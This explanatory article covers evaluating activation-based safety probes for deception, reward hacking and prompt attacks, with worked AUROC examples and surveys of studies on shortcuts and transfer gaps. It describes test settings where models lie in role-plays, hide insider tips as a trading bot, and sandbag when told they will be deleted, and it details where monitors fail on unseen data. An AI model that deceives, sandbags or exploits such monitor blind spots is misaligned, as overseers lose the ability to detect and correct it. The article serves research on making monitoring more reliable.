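# Leave-one-environment-out evaluation of safety probes

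## Probes, environments and AUROC

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags problems such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) or prompt attacks (text meant to make the model break its rules). Researchers usually validate a probe on examples held back from its training data, where it often scores near perfect. In leave-one-environment-out evaluation, a stricter test, they train the probe on examples from all sources but one, test it on the source they left out, and repeat this for each source. Scores on this test are usually lower and vary more. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran both tests on a collection of prompt attacks, and the score fell from 0.996 to 0.912, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

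### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called the activation vector for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta that several probe studies use, this vector has 4,096 entries.

To build a probe, a researcher collects labeled texts, such as 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one, runs the model on each text and saves the activations at one chosen layer. The researcher then reduces each text's activations to a single vector. Fomin, whose probes detect attacks in the user's prompt, takes the vector at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. Deception probes more often average over the answer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD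 Deception Detection*, average the layer-15 activations over all response tokens, and the standard probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) average over the same tokens at every layer.

The last step is to fit a logistic regression to these vectors:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the training examples' scores are as close as possible to their labels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, w and b together contain 4,097 numbers. One can picture w as a direction in activation space, and a text's score is higher the further its vector lies along that direction.

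Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average w · x over the tokens instead of averaging the vectors first, which gives the same number because the operation is linear. They choose the threshold τ separately, after training, and the system flags text whose score exceeds τ. Some of their probes replace the plain average with a small neural network or a learned weighting of tokens, but these also turn activations into one score, so the same tests apply.

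Developers want such detectors mainly because they cost little to run. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. Their best probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into production. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe to screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to compute.

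Deception gives developers a further reason to use probes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that a model's output can look harmless while the reasoning behind it is not. A monitor that reads only the output would then have little evidence of the deception.

### What counts as an environment

An environment is a set of examples from one dataset, one task setting or one method of eliciting the behaviour. Its examples share a format, a range of topics and a rule for assigning labels.

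The running example uses three deception settings from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Yoo and Skapars reused these settings with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the counts in the table come from their version.

| Environment | What the model reads | What makes a response deceptive | Honest / deceptive / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played deception | A simple scenario and a question that gives it a chance to lie | It lies in its role | 59 / 172 / 140 |
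| Insider-trading reports | A long conversation history in which it acts as a trading bot and receives a tip | It hides the tip in its report | 194 / 61 / 218 |
| Deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") | Tasks, with an instruction to do badly on some of them | It does badly on purpose | 375 / 246 / 379 |

A role-play can be as simple as a chatbot playing a dishonest car salesman. The trading environment is far more elaborate. As Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe it in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the model plays a bot called Alpha, partway through exchanges with various employees, and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In one sandbagging set, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses for a different purpose, the model answers test questions in biology,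 chemistry and cybersecurity, and the prompt warns that its developers will delete it if it turns out to know too much.

The labels differ as much as the texts do. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o grade every response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, then dropped the ambiguous ones, which made up more than a third of the examples in each environment. The remaining labels are also open to argument. Smith and colleagues compare a model in a role-play to an actor, who says false things without trying to fool anyone, and they doubt that lies told in character are the kind of deception a safety monitor should look for. They raise the same doubt about Alpha, because its trading scenario also gives the model a persona.

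An environment need not match a named dataset. Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying responses, contains several environments. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of its settings. In one, the model is instructed to deceive and lies by giving a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In another, the user states a harmful purpose and the model lies by denying that it knows the answer. In a third, the model lies by contradicting its own established self-description. Treating Liars' Bench as a single environment mixes these different definitions of a lie.

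### AUROC, worked by hand

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, calculated as the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

Suppose a probe scores three deceptive responses 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest responses 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each deceptive response with each honest one gives six pairs.

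| | Honest response at 0.6 | Honest response at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive response at 0.9 | right order | right order |
| Deceptive response at 0.7 | right order | right order |
| Deceptive response at 0.4 | wrong order | right order |

Five of the six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The area under the ROC curve gives the same figure. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. It rises to 2/3 as the threshold passes 0.9 and 0.7, moves right by 1/2 at 0.6, rises to 1 at 0.4, and moves right by another 1/2 at 0.2. The area under it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6.

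Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, because each comparison pairs one positive with one negative. Deceptive responses make up 74% of the usable role-play examples and 24% of the trading reports, so a detector that flags everything would be 74% accurate on the first and 24% accurate on the second. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on both, because every pair would be a tie.

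An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one more often than not. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an example in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained a probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. On the part of MASK about well-known facts, the AUROC was 0.374, so a random honest answer would get a higher score than a random lie about 63% of the time. The team guesses that the probe gives high scores to truthful answers where the assigned role calls for a lie, as when the model speaks for a company.

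In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report an even lower AUROC, with a clearer cause. In one of their datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they label a true statement a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on these labels reached an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its scores would raise this to 0.72, but nobody can tell that a probe needs reversing without labels from the new environment, and there are none when the probe is used on unfamiliar traffic.

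### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. In the earlier example of five responses, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three deceptive responses and wrongly flags one of the two honest ones. If every score is halved, the order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 5/6, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the probe flags nothing.

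Two detectors can also have nearly the same AUROC but catch different shares of positives at the false-alarm rate that matters. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a logistic-regression probe with a language model that judges records of an AI agent's work. The probe's AUROC was 0.947 and the judge's was 0.951. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of negatives, the probe caught 83% of the hacks and the judge caught 71%. The probe's test set, unlike the judge's, included agents that had refused an instruction to hack, so the exact difference is somewhat uncertain.

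For monitoring, TPR at 1% FPR is often more informative than AUROC. It is the share of positives caught (the true positive rate) when the threshold falsely flags 1% of negatives (the false positive rate). With 1,000 negatives, the threshold is the eleventh-highest negative score, which leaves ten negatives above it, and the TPR is the share of positives above it. Across a million harmless conversations, a 1% FPR still means 10,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter limit in several tests, setting classifier thresholds to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

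This measure needs many negatives. The role-play environment has only 59 honest responses, so one false alarm is already a false positive rate of 1.7%. The threshold therefore has to sit at the highest honest score, and one unusual response determines the result. Even the 194 honest trading reports allow only one false alarm.

The source of the negatives also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at 1% FPR, using a threshold set on chat data unrelated to deception. This is a sensible way to estimate how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary users. Honest answers from inside the trading scenario are harder to distinguish from the lies because both have the same topic and format, and the team says its probe sometimes fires at the topic of deception when there is no intent to deceive.

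### Two ways to test a probe

The two designs differ in where the test examples come from.

| | In-distribution validation | Leave-one-environment-out evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | Part of the examples from every environment | All environments but one |
| Tested on | The remaining examples from those same environments | The environment left out |
| Question | How well does the probe rank new examples from sources it trained on? | How well does it rank examples from a source it never trained on? |

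In-distribution validation might train a probe on 80% of the pooled examples from the three deception environments (role-plays, trading reports and sandbagging responses) and test it on the other 20%. Some papers call this source-split validation. Leave-one-environment-out evaluation trains a probe on two of the environments and tests it on the third, with three rounds, or folds, so that each environment is held out once. The transfer gap is the in-distribution AUROC minus the AUROC on the held-out environment.

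Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80% of each of their ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest. The in-distribution AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations evidently hold enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses within each of those nine datasets. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) cross-validates its classifiers inside the datasets it tests on, and presents its scores as a "diagnostic upper bound on separability" and not as the performance of a working monitor.

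The stricter design has many names, and papers apply it to different units of data. Fomin calls it leave-one-dataset-out and traces it to leave-one-domain-out, an established protocol in machine-learning research on how classifiers handle new kinds of data. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) uses leave-one-benchmark-out, training on six safety benchmarks and testing on the seventh. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, runs six held-out rotations over its sources, and other papers use the term leave-one-source-out.

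The choice of which unit to leave out changes how hard the test is. If a researcher leaves out one dataset of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its safety rules), the training data may still include jailbreaks from other datasets. Fomin also tries leave-one-category-out, which removes a whole type of attack.

Leave-one-environment-out evaluation differs from training on one environment and testing on several others, although papers often describe both as tests of generalisation. Yoo and Skapars trained on role-plays alone, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* similarly trains on instructed lies and tests on other types. Such results measure how well a probe trained on a single environment works on others, while a leave-one-environment-out score measures how well a probe works on one environment after training on all the others its developer has.

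## Why validation on the training environments scores too high

When the training environments contain shortcuts, features that predict the label in those environments but not in others, in-distribution validation overstates how well a probe will work elsewhere. For instance, the deceptive examples in a training set might have longer system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation) than the honest ones. A probe that responds to prompt length would then score well on both the training examples and the held-out ones, whether or not it detects deception.

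### A model with two features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) contains a simple mathematical model of this problem. The model divides an example's features into invariant ones, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental ones, whose distribution can change between environments. A version with one feature of each kind is small enough to work through by hand.

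Suppose each response has two features, a behaviour signal s and a shortcut c. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A feature's separation is its average among deceptive responses minus its average among honest ones, in standard deviations. The signal averages +0.5 for deceptive responses and −0.5 for honest ones, so its separation is 1, and this is the same in every environment. In the training environments, the shortcut averages +1.5 and −1.5, so its separation is 3.

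A linear probe computes the score w₁s + w₂c. In training, the average score of the two classes differs by w₁ + 3w₂, and the standard deviation of the score within a class is √(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

separation of the score = (w₁ + 3w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

The separation of the score is largest when the weights have the same ratio as the separations of s and c, 1 to 3. It is then (1 + 9) / √10, or about 3.16. Given enough data, logistic regression also learns weights in this ratio, because the log-odds of deception in this model are exactly s + 3c when the classes are the same size.

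To turn a separation d into an AUROC, take one random deceptive response and one random honest one. The difference between their scores, in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution with mean d and variance 2, because each score contributes a variance of 1. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In training, the AUROC is Φ(3.16 / 1.41) = Φ(2.24) = 0.987.

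In a new environment the weights stay the same, but the shortcut may have a different separation, k. The score's separation is then (1 + 3k) / √10. A probe that used only the signal would have a separation of 1 in every environment, and an AUROC of Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

| Environment | Shortcut's separation (k) | Separation of the score | AUROC with weights 1 and 3 | AUROC with the signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
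| Training | 3 | 10 / √10 = 3.16 | 0.987 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut absent | 0 | 1 / √10 = 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut reversed | −1 | −2 / √10 = −0.63 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Where the shortcut is absent, the probe does worse than the signal alone because c still varies from one response to the next. With weights of 1 and 3, the shortcut contributes nine tenths of the variance in the score, all of it now noise. A weakened shortcut can still help, and the two-feature probe beats the signal alone wherever k is above 0.72, about a quarter of its training value. Its AUROC falls below 0.5 only when k is below −1/3, where the shortcut is reversed strongly enough to outweigh the signal.

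A stronger shortcut raises the validation score and lowers the score elsewhere. If its separation in training were 6 instead of 3, the best weights would be 1 and 6. The AUROC would then be above 0.9999 in training and 0.55 where the shortcut is absent.

The signal in this model is weak, so even the best probe benefits from using the shortcut. But a perfect signal may not prevent the problem. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies linear models trained with the logistic regression loss. When the training classes can be separated perfectly, this training favours the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. That boundary can depend on the shortcut even if a stable feature would classify every example correctly. Perfect separation is often possible for probes. Here, the 231 usable role-play responses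 are far fewer than the 4,096 entries in each activation vector, so a perfect boundary almost certainly exists whatever the labels are. The margin may not be the only cause, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that linear networks trained with squared error also depend on shortcuts, even when the training controls the margin.

*Geometry-Lite* reports a measurement close to the one in the model. In its leave-one-benchmark-out test, linear boundaries were fitted to the training benchmarks and used to separate safe from unsafe prompts. Averaged over nine language models and seven held-out benchmarks, the separation was 2.70 standard deviations on the training benchmarks and 1.17 on the held-out benchmark. If the scores were normally distributed, those separations would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.80. Some of the drop may be ordinary overfitting,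 since the 2.70 comes from the data used to fit the boundaries. A simpler method, which uses the direction from one class average to the other, gave separations of about 1.0 in training and 1.2 on the held-out benchmark, so the fitted boundary's large advantage in training did not carry over to the held-out benchmark.

### Why a random split misses the shortcut

A random split puts examples from every environment in both the training and validation sets. In the two-feature model, the shortcut has a separation of 3 in both sets, so the validation AUROC is 0.987. This correctly estimates how well the probe will rank new responses from the same environments. More validation data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.59. Cross-validation, which repeats the random split several times, has the same limitation.

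The validation score also contains almost no information about how much the probe uses the signal. A probe with all its weight on the shortcut has an AUROC of Φ(3 / √2), or 0.983, in the training environments. The probe that uses both features scores only 0.004 higher. With a few hundred validation examples, random error could easily hide that difference, even though the shortcut-only probe contains no information about deception.

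Holding out a whole environment can expose the shortcut, but only if the shortcut is missing, weaker or reversed there. If one language model wrote the deceptive responses for every environment and repeated the same phrase in all of them, the probe could use that phrase in every fold, and the held-out score would also be too high.

### Shortcuts in real probes

Experiments that change the suspected shortcut and the label separately give the clearest evidence that probes use shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with one dataset for each class. Accuracy on a random split was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to remove the harm but keep the grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The classifiers still flagged between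 63% and 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which shows that they had been detecting the phrasing.

The classifiers also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and it was more than 95% accurate on most random splits. A high score on those splits therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the activation classifiers used the same words.

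In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran a similar test on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The training data paired questions from standard benchmarks with casual messages from real users, so a prompt's format predicted its label. Devbunova then tested the probe on two sets that broke this link: the opening turns of dialogues from a conversational benchmark, and real users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts the probe classified as tests.

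| | Prompts from tests | Prompts from users |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe responded almost entirely to format. The prompts in the two training sets had matching lengths, which rules out prompt length as the cause. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. A new probe that Devbunova trained on all four sets classified only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages as tests. But that result comes from a random split of the same four sets, so it doesn't measure how well the new probe would work on a fifth.

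Lie detectors have related problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that several existing probes were trained on data in which the system prompt reveals the label by telling the model whether to be honest. They built three test sets in which truth conflicts with a feature that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the lie follows the instruction. In another, earlier examples make the false answer the more likely continuation. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. All eight probes they took from earlier work failed at least one of these tests. The tests correspond to the last row of the two-feature table, where the shortcut points the wrong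 way.

A low score in a new environment could also mean that the activations contain no usable signal there. Yoo and Skapars ruled this out for their deception data. Their probe trained on role-plays had an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained on those environments reached 0.936 and 0.869. They then trained a probe on the same role-plays but let it use only about 15 directions on average, which they chose using labels from the target environment. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-plays therefore contained enough information to train a probe that transferred fairly well, but choosing the right directions required the extra labels. Restricting the probe to the directions it had originally weighted most heavily did not help.

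### Environments with only one class

Shortcuts are easiest to learn when environments contain different shares of positive examples, because any feature that identifies the environment then helps to predict the label. Suppose a detector scores every role-play 1 and every trading report 0. It uses no information about deception, but its AUROC on the two environments pooled would be 0.75, because 74% of the usable role-plays and only 24% of the trading reports are deceptive. Within either environment alone, its AUROC would be 0.5.

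If one environment were entirely deceptive and the other entirely honest, the same detector would have an AUROC of 1.0 on the pooled data. Many safety datasets have this form because researchers collect attacks in one place and ordinary requests in another. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main evaluation, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. Another, BIPIA, is 95% attacks.

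In medical imaging, for example, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans that takes its tumour images from some sources and its tumour-free images from another. A classifier that read only the file headers separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.959. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) reports on networks whose malignant training images all came from one dataset and whose negative ones all came from another. On a third dataset, the networks classified nearly every image as malignant, and their accuracy was close to chance.

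When each label has its own dataset, analyzing those examples alone cannot show whether a probe detects the label or the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to identify three kinds of logical reasoning, using one benchmark for each. The probes were 100% accurate, and so were probes trained to identify the benchmark, since the two sets of labels were identical. After they removed from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity and two format features, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the original separation was entirely due to format. But removing the benchmark's identity also removes the reasoning label, because each determines the other, so accuracy would have fallen even if the probes had detected real differences in reasoning.

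Mixing both classes in every environment removes this shortcut but leaves others. For example, the attacks in a mixed dataset may all come from one template, while its harmless prompts come from many. Fomin still found that accuracy dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five mixed datasets.

### Fomin's tests on prompt-attack probes

To look for shortcuts inside his prompt-attack probes, Fomin first trained a classifier to name the source dataset of each prompt from the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations from the last layer, and 96.6% of the time using sparse features. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest dataset about 14%. The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers,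 nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept.

Datasets that resemble each other are harder to tell apart. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a linear probe on another model identified which of seven chat datasets a conversation came from with 53.3% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Fomin's datasets range from office emails to tool calls, so they are much easier to distinguish. In either case, high accuracy shows that a probe can detect the source, but not that a probe trained to detect attacks uses that information.

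To investigate that, Fomin measured how much the weight of each sparse feature depends on a single dataset. He trained the probe once on all the datasets and again with each one left out, and defined the retention of feature j as

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. A feature with a full weight of 2.0 that drops to 0.06 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.03, however stable it is in the other rounds. A negative value means that the weight changed sign.

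Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. On the Llama model, it is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7. It also depends on how many features are included, ranging from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200 at a threshold of 0.5.

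Six of the 14 flagged features on the Llama model were fairly good at separating attacks from harmless prompts across the whole collection, and lost their weight only when a particular dataset was missing. A simple check of how often a feature appears in each class would not have found them. But low retention can also flag a useful feature. Fomin traces six of the 14 to Mosscap, a set of password extraction attempts that is almost the only data of that type in the collection. A feature that really detected password extraction would also lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because few other examples would support it.

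To remove information about the source, Fomin next found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best predicted the dataset, deleted them from every activation vector and trained the probe again. In the two-feature model, deleting the shortcut would raise the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76 wherever the shortcut is absent. In Fomin's experiment, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions instead lowered it by only 0.02 points on average over ten repeats. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks are in the output of software tools.

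Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks. The probe's weights support this, with 9.2% of their magnitude in the 16 deleted directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. However, some overlap is inevitable in this collection because 11 of the 17 datasets contain a single class. A direction that separates attacks from harmless prompts therefore also helps to identify the dataset, and deleting either kind of direction partly deletes the other.

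Fomin does not claim that the flagged shortcuts cause the transfer gap. When he deleted all 14 from the Llama probe's features, the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. He attributes this to redundancy, since other features among the 131,072 can take over. David and Fomin (2026) repeat in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the flagged features do not account for the gap. Deleting the 22 flagged features on Gemma-3-27B raised held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, the largest gain from any of the seven fixes Fomin tried.

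These results are compatible with many small shortcuts spread over thousands of features, which would survive the deletion of any 14, but the gap could also have another cause. The two-feature model assumes that the behaviour signal lies along the same direction in every environment, which may be false. David and Fomin computed the direction from harmless prompts to attacks separately for each source of attacks. On Gemma-4-12B, the directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). If the true signals were perpendicular, a probe trained on one source would do no better than chance on another, even without shortcuts. But each direction also reflects the style of its source, so the low similarity could come partly from shortcuts. The mismatch between sources was much less of a problem on the Llama and Qwen models they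 tested, where a direction computed from the other sources separated a new source's attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.93.

### Picking the best of many settings

Validation scores can also be too high because researchers often train a probe at every layer, with several settings, and report the best validation score. Each score contains some random error, and the highest is likely to be one that the error raised. Suppose probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have a true AUROC of 0.95, and their validation scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 32 will then score about 0.97 on average. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes' scores have similar errors and the inflation is usually smaller.

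Studies of other kinds of probes suggest how much choosing a layer on the test data can inflate scores. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, this choice raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, a middle layer appeared to beat the final one only because of this choice. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) selected layers of language models on validation data and then scored them on a separate test split. Nine of 12 models scored lower on the test split, and the average absolute difference was 4.3%. Part of that difference is noise, because the test scores came from three training runs per model and the validation scores from seven.

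Testing the final choice on fresh examples from the same environments removes the error that comes from picking a lucky setting, but not the error that comes from a shortcut. Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, 0.997 on separate test sets from six of the same sources, and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Because the score didn't drop on the separate test sets, a lucky setting can't explain the drop on the held-out datasets. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls the selection effect the "winner's curse" and describes the usual remedy as nested cross-validation, which uses one set of splits to choose settings and another to measure performance.

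Using held-out scores to choose settings inflates those scores in the same way. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) picks the best layer separately for each held-out domain, so it treats all its held-out scores as optimistic upper bounds. Fomin compared four language models and chose the layer with the highest overall held-out accuracy for each, which would make the reported gaps slightly too small.

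Selecting a probe on validation data can also make a shortcut more damaging. In the two-feature model, the probe with weights 1 and 3 has a validation AUROC of 0.987, while the probe that uses only the signal has one of 0.76. A researcher would naturally choose the first probe, but its AUROC drops to 0.59 where the shortcut is absent.

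## How large the gap is in published studies

In published studies, the transfer gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 0.4, partly because the studies use different designs. Training on a single dataset and testing on others is usually a harder test than leaving one dataset out, because a single dataset has no examples that would correct a shortcut that works throughout it. Gaps from the two designs therefore can't be compared directly.

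### Prompt attacks with one dataset held out

Fomin ran a full leave-one-environment-out evaluation on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Attacks make up 47% of the prompts and include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. He merged two sets of password attacks that share a system prompt, which left 17 datasets and so 17 folds for each language model.

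Cross-validation gave nearly the same AUROC on all four models, from 0.996 to 0.999. The held-out scores were lower and more spread out, at 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The gap is about twice as large on the two Qwen models as on the other two, and a developer could not have predicted this from the cross-validation scores. Each held-out AUROC is computed from the pooled scores of all 17 folds, because AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class.

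Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which let Fomin compare the probe's accuracy on new examples from a source it was trained on with its accuracy when that source was left out of training. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
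| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Instruction overrides and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The Deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so a gap of 2.5 points is about three prompts. A small gap also doesn't mean the probe is good. On Deepset, accuracy was only about 80% even when the training data included other Deepset prompts.

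Results for the same held-out dataset can differ greatly between models. InjecAgent contains 1,054 attacks and no harmless prompts. When it was held out, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 28.7% using activations from layer 50 and 64.8% using the final layer. These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so every attack on Qwen-3.5-2B scored below 0.5, and a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

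Results also depend on which token the probe reads. When Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B read the last token of the whole prompt, a few positions after the end of the user's message, it caught 29.1% of the held-out email attacks in LLMail, down from 71.4%, but 65.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 42.8%.

Fomin's average gap is probably somewhat too small. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the "held-out" prompts had appeared in training. Several harmless datasets also have accuracies near 100% in both tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

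### Deception probes on a 70B model

The best transfer results for deception come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a probe on one very simple dataset that contains no lies. Each pair of training examples contains the same true statement, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that it could still end in either the truth or a lie.

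On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-plays, 0.983 on sandbagging and 0.999 on the trading bot's reports. It had an AUROC of 0.974 when the bot's boss asked directly whether it knew about a merger in advance. These are strong results, especially for a probe trained in one environment.

Some of the choices behind these results favoured the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out responses they could not clearly label as honest or deceptive. When they assigned those responses to one class or the other, the AUROC fell to 0.913 on role-plays and 0.978 on trading reports, but hardly changed on sandbagging. They also chose the probe's layer by its performance on role-plays, using an earlier version of the model, so the role-plays were not entirely unseen. The set with the boss's question has only 24 honest responses and 630 deceptive ones.

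AUROC also did not reflect a weakness at the probe's threshold. When the team moved the probe two layers later, its AUROC was still fairly high, but the share of deceptive responses it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell to almost zero on both trading sets.

The training data made a large difference. A second probe, trained on role-plays, perfectly separated new role-plays and did slightly better than the first probe on trading reports, but it did much worse on sandbagging. The team suggests that the first probe did better on sandbagging because its training data and the sandbagging prompts both instruct the model to lie.

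### Deception probes on smaller models

In 2026, another researcher tested the same kind of probe on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and two from Gemma. The researcher first reproduced the team's published AUROCs exactly from its released scores, then ran the 70B model's responses through all five smaller models, so the text and labels stayed the same and only the activations changed.

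For each model, the researcher trained separate probes on role-plays, insider trading and sandbagging, and tested each probe on the other two datasets. Within a dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 tests on other datasets, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

The worst results came from probes trained on role-plays and tested on sandbagging. Their AUROCs were 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273, so the ranking was reversed on every model. The standard errors were at most 0.016, far too small for chance to explain the reversal. The other 25 results averaged only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

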